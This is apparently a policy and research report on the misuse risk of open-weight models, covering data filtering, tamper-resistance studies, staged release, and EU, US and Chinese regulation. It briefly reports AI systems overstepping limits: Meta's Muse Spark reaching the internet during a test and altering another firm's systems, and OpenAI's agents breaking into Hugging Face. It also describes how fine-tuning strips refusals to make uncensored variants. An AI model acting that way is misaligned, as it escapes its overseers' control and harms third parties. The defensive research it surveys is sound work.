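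An attack that nobody has linked to GLM-5.3 may still have involved it. The victim of a break-in can see the commands sent to its machines, but not which model produced them. Attackers who use a model only to find a flaw or write an exploit leave even less evidence of its role. The same lack of linked attacks would be expected if criminals had hardly used GLM-5.3, if they had used it often without disclosing it, or if they were still learning to fit it into their work.

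Lambert was therefore right that no visible catastrophe followed in the first month, but this does not show that the release added little harm. Brockman's forecast of a significantly worse threat is no better supported, because the rising totals of flaws and breaches could also be due to closed models or to more people looking. Better evidence could come from servers seized by police, hosting companies that examine how customers use the model, or criminal forums where sellers name it. Investigators could also compare how quickly attackers exploited newly patched flaws before and after August, both in software that GLM-5.3 handles well and in software that it does not.

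## What developers can do before releasing weights

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to work on safety, but the published model still refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Once weights are public, the developer's filters, monitoring and bans don't apply to copies that other people run, so lasting protection has to come from what the model learned in training or from the decision about what to publish. Developers have other options besides a short delay, though several look weaker in outside tests than in the papers that introduced them.

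### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model trained without text about biological threats still lacks that knowledge after release. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary web text and some on a filtered version.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each training document against a list of terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the rest and removed those it classified as hazardous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with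 two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the main training documents.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons. The standard test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed the questions that models could answer correctly without reading them. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, but they did about as well on unrelated subjects. When the models had to rate each answer separately instead of choosing from a list, the filtered ones did no better than chance.

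When the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. That difference matters because most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm, but Tse and colleagues warn that they can weaken its safeguards by accident.

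The resistance is modest in absolute terms. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors and used less than 0.06% as much text as the models' original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. The fairly harmless documents and questions they used had cost their makers over $200,000, and assembling truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. But only one group would have to do that work if it then published the retrained model.

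Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies later. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a plan pieced together from dozens of papers, which a novice might not understand. On the other hand, a model may need some background knowledge to search well. Casper and colleagues note that human experts find better answers online than novices do, but they knew of no tests of whether the same holds for large models.

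### What later experiments add

Several teams have since studied whether filtering works in other kinds of models and whether it can be more precise. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers typically publish the weights of these models. Leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data lowered performance especially on virus-related tasks, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

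*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a developer who filters whole documents out of the training data also loses useful text. The developer can instead hide only the unwanted words.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used the documents that filtering had removed. Every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting that text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and measured how much further training on medical text a model needed to match an unfiltered one. A billion-weight model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The gap grew with model size, from three times as much text at 113 million weights to twenty times as much at a billion.

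The twentyfold improvement is still small in absolute terms. The method withstood about two million tokens of fine-tuning, or roughly twenty books, compared with about one book for filtering alone. This is far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and a different subject, and measured how well a model predicts medical papers rather than how it answers dangerous questions. The method also made the models somewhat worse at biology.

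Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. Casper and colleagues conclude from results so far that filtering works for whole fields of science but works poorly for narrow topics and simple tendencies such as rudeness. They leave open whether it can separate abilities as closely linked as attacking and defending software. A model that can't recognise a security flaw is worse at programming. GLM-5.3's gains in exploiting flaws also came from practice in simulated workspaces late in its training, which filtering web text would not have affected. Z.ai could have left out some of those exercises, but only if it had foreseen their effect.

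### Why ignorance lasts longer than refusals

Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. Because refusal is one general behavior, a small change to the weights is enough to undo it, and the model does not have to be taught anything new. A small change can also undo unlearning, which tries to suppress a subject after the model has learned it. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers have reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples.

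If a model was never trained on hazardous facts, undoing a single behavior will not expose them. Anyone who wants the model to have those facts must find them and train them in. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* announcement argues that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with misuse if it has no knowledge of the subject.

Filtering toxic text out of training data has sometimes made models easier to manipulate, while filtering out biology text has worked. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text and may resist it better after seeing examples. Precise facts, by contrast, come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove.

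*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenges part of this account. The researchers retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the speed of relearning depends partly on numerical properties of the weights unrelated to what the model knows. After brief training on biology test questions, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on them and the unfiltered one 68.9%. When the researchers first made an adjustment to the filtered model that took little compute and left its answers unchanged, it reached 69.3%. The opposite adjustment made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

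Rosati and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a model cannot be certified as safe just by showing that its weights hold no information about the forbidden subject. They construct a simple model that meets this condition exactly and still learns the forbidden task in a single update. A guarantee would therefore have to limit how fast a model can learn as well as the information in its weights.

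The proof is still valid, but the experiment was narrower. It ran for only 293 updates, and the researchers limit their conclusion to those runs. On questions the models had not seen, the adjusted filtered model still scored lower (54% against 60%), although with three runs each, the gap could be due to chance. Improving on test questions is also easier than learning a field. Filtering still has the best record of any protection built into the weights, but 10,000 steps is not a guaranteed minimum.

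### Training a model to resist modification

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its refusals harder to remove. Some simulate an attacker during training and reward the model for continuing to refuse. Others disrupt the internal patterns that lead to harmful answers. If these methods worked, a developer could release a model that retained its knowledge of biology but still refused to misuse it.

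Teams that invent these defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Independent testers have rarely confirmed this. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the difference to each team having chosen its own attacks and measure of success. It applies nine kinds of modification to every model and tries 40 settings for each.

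The researchers tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama 3 model to which other teams had added defences. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were, and counted a modification only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model, including the five with added defences, had at least one weakness that raised its harmful-answer score above 0.74.

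This result counts only models that stayed capable, so it is more serious than a count of lost refusals, which would include models that comply but talk nonsense. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, so they were not dangerous themselves, but a developer has little reason to trust a defence on a large model if it fails on a small one. Such a defence can still slow down a careless or unskilled user, but it adds very little protection against someone who will try 40 settings or download a model from someone who did.

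### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A developer that filters a sensitive subject out of its training data withholds that knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. It could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but that would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), from AE Studio with collaborators at Anthropic, proposes a cheaper method. It adds a small block of extra weights for each sensitive subject. During training, virology text always updates the virology block but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Deleting the block later removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

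In the most realistic experiment, an 800-million-weight model had blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. Deleting blocks worked about as well as filtering the training data, and took one training run instead of five. It worked better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. In that test, the model with deleted blocks did only as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because the filter had missed the unlabelled material. Real training data is badly labelled, so this may be the paper's most useful finding.

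The tests of resistance were light. The simulated attacker had about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect that a stronger attacker could recover some of the removed knowledge. Removal improved with model size, up to 5 billion weights, relative to ordinary models of the same size, but they acknowledge that the larger models still retained more knowledge of the removed subjects than the smaller ones did. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and is unsure whether it ever will.

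Modular training has to start at the beginning, so it can't help a developer whose model is already trained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory try to move hazardous knowledge that a model already has. Many large models contain blocks of weights called "experts" and use only a few of them for any given piece of text. The researchers add new experts, train the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in them, and delete them before release. A round of unlearning then suppresses some of the hazardous knowledge that remains.

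The table shows how a Qwen model with 35 billion weights did on a biology test where guessing scores about 25%.

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% |
| New experts deleted, then unlearning | 32.4% |
| Developer fine-tunes the full model, then deletes the experts | 42.8% |
| Someone fine-tunes the stripped model | 63.0% |

The 42.8% in the paper's summary is what a developer would see if it did its own final training before release. The last row is the result that users of an open-weight model would produce. That result is still better than unlearning alone, the strongest alternative, which rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But the fine-tuning in these tests used ordinary text, and someone who wanted to restore the model's biology knowledge would use biology text.

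Deleting the experts also made the models worse at legitimate science, enough that a medical student would notice. A second model scored 68.2% on biology and health subjects with the experts deleted and 85.8% with unlearning alone, while its scores on all other subjects differed by only a point.

### Staged release, vetting, smaller models and withholding

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and limit who gets it, but each way of limiting access disadvantages legitimate users.

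| Choice | What it can achieve | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Reveals problems while the developer can still act | Local use, privacy and a permanent copy, for as long as the stage lasts |
| Vetted access | Keeps out people who fail the checks | Access, for anyone who is new, foreign or in a hurry |
| A smaller or less capable open model | Keeps the strongest abilities on the developer's servers | The best performance on their own machines |
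| Withholding | Delays everyone until a rival publishes an equal | Every benefit of open weights |

Developers can offer hosted fine-tuning as one stage of a staged release. Companies that sell hosted fine-tuning normally screen customers' training examples for harmful content. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer deciding whether to publish the weights would usually not want to restrict the examples, because it wants to see what people will do with the model once nobody can stop them.

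If a developer first offers the model through a service that records what users do, and announces that the weights will follow in two weeks, people who plan serious misuse have good reason to wait. A trial period with no observed misuse is therefore weak evidence that nobody will misuse the weights. The trial is better at revealing abilities the developer missed, since honest users find those too. It is most useful if the developer decides beforehand which findings would stop the release.

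Developers could in theory keep more control over a model by tying it to certified hardware, so that a copy would not run anywhere else. Casper and colleagues doubt this is practical, because it needs specialised secure machines that many smaller organisations could not afford.

Vetting can exclude legitimate users, such as the defenders abroad who lost access to Mythos, or a company that has an emergency before it has registered.

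Publishing a smaller model is a sensible compromise if the developer tests it separately, because size alone is a poor guide to what a model can do. GLM-5.3-Flash, less than half the size of the full model, still built a working attack on Chrome. A developer could instead publish a version that is weaker in only one subject. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the sensitive blocks from the public version. A vetted laboratory could then use the complete model on the developer's servers. Most users would lose little, but the approach depends on their being unable to restore what was deleted.

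Withholding the weights sacrifices more than any other option. Tse and colleagues list several benefits of open weights, including security teams' freedom to run a strong model on their own machines, and all of these would be lost. If the developer is only weeks ahead of the next open model, the public would lose these benefits in exchange for a few weeks' delay.

### How developers decide that a model is too dangerous

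A release threshold is a level of danger, set in advance, at which a developer will not release a model's weights. OpenAI came closest to applying one in public when it trained gpt-oss to be as harmful as it could and checked whether the result reached its High level. Meta's 2025 framework also set a threshold, but it covered only catastrophes that could not happen without the particular model being assessed.

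Most published frameworks fit hosted models better than open-weight ones. They commonly rely on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor for misuse and withdraw the model, which is impossible once the weights are released. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

Their own framework has red lines and also yellow lines, which are early signs that should prompt stronger precautions. Under the framework, how much stricter the limits should be for open weights than for a hosted model depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. These are reasonable questions, but two developers could answer them differently and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

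Other open-weight developers have said less. DeepSeek published no safety evaluations when it released R1, so outsiders could not tell at the time what result, if any, would have stopped the release. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release. A developer that never runs this test cannot apply a threshold for what its model could do after such fine-tuning.

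A release threshold is useful only if the developer specifies which ability counts, how testers will measure it with the model's refusals removed, and what score rules out release. The developer should publish the threshold before it has the test results. Otherwise it will be tempted to conclude that an expensive finished model scores just below the threshold.

### Licences

A licence can forbid users from removing safeguards, but it constrains only people who obey it or whom the developer can identify and sue. An anonymous account that publishes uncensored variants is hard to sue.

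A licence could deter companies from selling access to an uncensored variant, because they have names, addresses and customers. One company has sold access to such a variant of a Mistral model. A licence could also require hosting firms to keep a filter running. Casper and colleagues note that methods for working out a model's ancestry from its weights could help developers enforce such terms, though these methods do not yet work across a whole platform.

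Enforcement also requires a willing developer, and developers have already given up most of these rights by releasing the current flagship models under permissive licences. Restrictive terms may deter law-abiding users who can't tell whether their project is allowed, but not criminals.

### What still matters when uncensored variants exist

If an equally capable uncensored model is already available, making refusals harder to remove does little to stop determined misusers, who will use the other model instead. Ordinary refusals are still worth having for the many people who use the official version.

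Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data is more useful when uncensored variants are widely available, because the usual methods for creating variants remove refusals without adding expertise. Each variant of a filtered model therefore starts out lacking the same knowledge as its parent. Filtering achieves little if the new model is no better than older models that already have the knowledge. It matters when the new model is the most capable one available, because attackers would then have to choose between a stronger model with little knowledge of pathogens and a weaker one with more.

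That choice would get worse for them over time if all the leading open developers filtered, because the models that know the most about dangerous biology would fall further behind in general ability. A single strong unfiltered release would end this, so the benefit of filtering, unlike that of a good refusal, depends on what competitors release.

Staged release and thresholds also matter most for the leading open model, whose developer has time to test before competitors catch up. A developer well behind the leaders can usually publish after lighter checks, unless its model is unusually strong in one dangerous subject or much easier to run.

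A developer has to filter training data before or during the main training run, months before it knows how capable the model will be. If it waits for the worst-case test results, it can no longer use filtering, the cheapest and most durable protection, and must instead remove knowledge after training, publish a weaker model, or not publish at all.

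## What governments and hosting platforms can do

Filtering training data works best if all the leading open developers do it. A government can require every developer in its jurisdiction to take the same precautions, and a hosting platform can make a variant easier or harder to find and install. Neither can recall copies that people already have. The main measures differ in whom they bind and which part of the marginal risk formula they change.

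| Measure | Whom it binds | What it reduces | Effect once variants circulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers of new models | The help a new model gives attackers, if a bad result changes the release | Only on models stronger than those already out |
| Ban on using certain models | Companies that obey the law | The number of actors, slightly | Very little on criminals |
| Export controls on weights | Developers, before they publish | The help a new model gives attackers abroad | None on published weights |
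| Removal from platforms | People who publish or repackage variants | The share of actors who try, by making variants less convenient | Partial, since copies survive elsewhere |
| Prosecution | People who commit crimes with AI or sell services for that purpose | The number of actors and the share who try | Full, whichever model they used |
| Stronger defences | Mainly software makers and public services | Attackers' chance of success and the harm per success | Full, whichever model attackers use |

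### European rules

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including Chinese and American ones. The company must normally document how it built the model, inform businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties but must still have the copyright policy and publish the training data summary.

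The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer must then test the model, including with hostile prompts, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), since August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

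Most of the models that people uncensor fall far below the limit. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 7% of the limit. Limits of this kind also miss the clearest existing harm, which is abusive pictures. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) points out that the image models people use to make them take far less computing to train than the models such proposals target.

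The makers of uncensored variants have almost no duties under the EU AI Act. Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the change is large. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model, and removing refusals takes far less. The Act can therefore affect variants mainly through the original models, for example if testing leads a developer to leave out some dangerous knowledge.

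### American rules

In 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to report on open-weight models. In July 2024 the NTIA advised the government not to restrict them yet but to monitor them, by collecting evidence of risk, evaluating it and staying ready to act. This was reasonable advice when there was little evidence of marginal risk. Its weakness is that nobody can recall weights after release, so if monitoring reveals a danger in a released model, the government can act only on later releases.

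No federal law yet requires developers to test open-weight models before publishing them. The government tests closed models by agreement, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing in May. In August the White House presented companies with a voluntary framework that includes a 30-day government review before release. The framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

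Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that excluding open models from the White House's framework leaves out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. But the framework relies on cooperation, so it might not have reached them anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to add powerful open models. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the White House added them.

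For closed models, the scheme is less voluntary than its name implies. The executive order behind it, signed on 2 June, states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it broadly only after officials agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law, public standards or a right of appeal. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, including open-weight ones, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

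Some US states have their own rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks, but developers don't need the state's approval to release a model. New York has passed a similar law. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that would require independent tests every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

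Several federal proposals go further. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have let the government block unsafe models, placed a legal duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state AI laws. By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*: SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests, with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

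A power to shut down models works for hosted services, because the provider can switch the model off. With open-weight models, the government has to act before the weights are released. MONITOR comes closest to this because it would require approval before the release of any advanced model. Courts might limit such a system. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends either way that any licensing scheme include constitutional protections.

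### What mandatory tests could achieve

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that publishing a model's weights should not exempt its developer from testing. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which MacCarthy believes should face the same scrutiny.

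Safety rules for open models can use tests that don't rely on the models' safeguards. If testers remove the refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the results apply to the variants that other people will make. This is a better answer to the common objection that such rules are pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards than the one MacCarthy gives. He replies that people can also remove the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their output. That understates the difference, since a host that discovers such a trick can block it for everyone.

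Governments can already test some open models without the developer's consent. The American and British institutes published their results for Kimi K3 before the scheduled release of its weights, but they had no power to delay it. Mandatory testing would give governments that power, at least over companies that want to do business in their countries.

A rule covering every new model would burden small developers with almost no gain in safety, because most new models are weaker than ones already in circulation. Stanford HAI also warned that licensing, and liability for whatever users do with a modified copy, would hurt open developers disproportionately. Exempting models much weaker than the best available open model would avoid most of this burden, provided that fixed red lines still apply to them. Tests cannot affect variants that already exist, so they are useful only if they stop or change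 the few releases that would give attackers something new.

### China's position and its draft export controls

Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, the Chinese government has more direct influence over the next open-weight baseline than the US government does. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that the Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing weights at any time. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

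China also gains from open releases because they spread Chinese technology and goodwill abroad and help startups attract investors and staff. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they also benefit when other people run the models. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end the policy, because the state already monitors the platforms that dissidents would need to reach a large audience. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could plausibly change officials' minds. Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a July speech, which Webster reads as evidence that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two.

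In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

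These rules would bind Chinese developers before they publish a model's weights, which is when a restriction can work. They would not affect variants already in circulation. The simplified licensing suggests that Beijing wants to be able to block particular releases rather than end open models altogether. How much the rules reduce marginal risk will depend on which models officials refuse to license, and on whether they consider the danger to the whole world or only to China.

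If China stopped open releases, the gap between open and closed models would probably widen. By Raschka's December estimates of general ability, the gap would be nearly three months longer if the leading open model were Amazon's Ergo instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. American open developers might also slow down, since many of them build on Chinese models.

### Bans and export controls in the United States

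The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived a debate in Washington over Chinese models, and officials discussed ways to discourage American companies from using them. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had already considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would require a government licence for dealings with them. Officials were now also considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and an article in Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

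By late November the government had imposed none of these. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that officials were discussing a milder plan that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Two committee chairmen in the House of Representatives have also opened an inquiry into companies that use Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

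A ban on using Chinese models would bind companies such as Airbnb, which runs part of its customer service on Qwen, but it would do little to stop people who misuse models. A ransomware gang would download a model even if its developer were on the Entity List. A ban could still serve other aims, such as reducing American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but those have little to do with uncensored variants. It would also be hard to define, because the law would have to specify how much retraining makes a Chinese model American. The coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and Thomson Reuters says that it substantially retrained the Qwen model it uses.

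A ban would also take useful tools away from defenders, which is partly why Uren (2026) opposes one in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what would usually take days.

Export controls are hard to apply to open weights because publishing a file on the internet exports it to every country at once. In January 2025 the Biden administration put controls on the weights of certain closed models but excluded published weights, as the forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. To control open weights, the government would have to make developers check the identity of everyone who downloads them. An article on the legal site Just Security argues that such checks would destroy open access while doing little about misuse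 at home.

The US government's one attempt to control access to finished models applied to hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar abilities remained available elsewhere. However, the order took effect at once, and no order about published weights could do that.

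*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, Lawfare, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints, which are suppliers that many users depend on and that the law can reach. Two candidates remain at that stage. Platforms such as Hugging Face distribute the files, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the processors to run them. MacCarthy would use both to enforce a ban on models that fail a safety test. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but also points to the firms that provide access to models.

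A hosting ban works better against large models than small ones. Few people can run Kimi K3 without renting data-centre hardware, so forbidding American cloud companies to host it would inconvenience many attackers. The same rule would not affect a variant with 8 billion weights running on a home computer. MacCarthy compares a ban to gun laws, which reduce harm even though criminals break them. The comparison is imperfect because somebody has to make and smuggle each gun, whereas copying a file is free. He also mentions copyright infringement, which is a closer parallel. Laws against it have made copying less convenient but have not ended it.

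MacCarthy concedes that the main gap is abroad, where American law cannot easily reach servers, companies or customers. He proposes cooperating with China on narrowly defined dangers that both countries face, and suggests that making safety tests a condition of selling in the United States would give Washington something to bargain with.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, as talk of a ban spread, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter, available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July.

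The signatories argue that open weights let startups and public institutions build on advanced AI without training it themselves, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they don't think a ban is the right response, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need comparably strong models. They add that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

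Amodei agrees with much of this. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated banning open models, and he calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. That risk is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it keeps secret. His second worry is misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks. He thinks open models may carry more of this risk, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

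He proposes three measures instead: tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a rival's output), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they would endanger it too.

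Both sides therefore oppose a ban and want specific legal remedies for improper distillation, though the signatories put more emphasis on protecting legitimate uses of distillation. They disagree on three claims.

| Question | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Does openness make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because more people can examine a model and strengthen it | Not necessarily, and the opposite is at least as likely |
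| Does wide access favour defenders? | Defenders need it to keep up with attackers | Perhaps not, above all in biology |
| What should justify restrictions? | "Real and demonstrated harms" | The results of tests before release |

The signatories are right that researchers who study safeguards depend on open weights. TamperBench, for example, could compare defences only because its testers could modify 21 models. But the researchers' findings go into future models and don't repair the copies already in circulation. Much of this work also uses small models, so it doesn't require the release of the most dangerous ones.

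Whether access favours defenders depends on the field. A software company can use a model to find a flaw and ship the repair within weeks, and Hugging Face's investigation shows that a defender may need a model without a host's restrictions. Amodei contrasts this with biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and delivering a vaccine takes years. This difference in speed is real, but the evidence that models give novices this ability is much weaker. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit, though those models are now well out of date.

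The dispute over what should justify restrictions is about the burden of proof. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for email fraud, where each case is small and evidence accumulates quickly, but not for a pandemic, where the first demonstration could be the disaster itself. Testing models before release is better suited to dangers of that kind. The letter doesn't rule out such tests, and OpenAI signed it and then asked Congress in September to make testing mandatory, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

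Companies on both sides of the open-weight debate have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips. Microsoft rents out computing power, and Meta publishes open models. Hugging Face and Ollama, which distribute open models, also signed in support, as did Lambert's newsletter and the company that had commissioned an uncensored variant of a Mistral model. Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, sells access to closed models, so cheap open rivals threaten its income.

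Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei answers that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but that this has never been his goal. His own proposals would also help Anthropic, because chip controls and action on distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. OpenAI sells mostly closed models and has warned policymakers about powerful open ones, yet it signed the letter. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't show whether the claims are true.

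### What hosting platforms can do

A platform such as Hugging Face can label a repository, require people to request access before downloading it, or remove it. Labels warn people who might otherwise install a variant without realising it is uncensored, but they don't stop anyone who is looking for one. An access request creates a record, which may deter someone who plans a crime. Requiring requests works only as long as nobody uploads a copy that anyone can download freely.

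10a Labs concludes that removing an original uncensored variant does little to reduce supply, because it is already available from other accounts, in other file formats and in other catalogues. One account had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored variants, the second-highest number of any account, and disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. Copies derived from that account's work remained available elsewhere.

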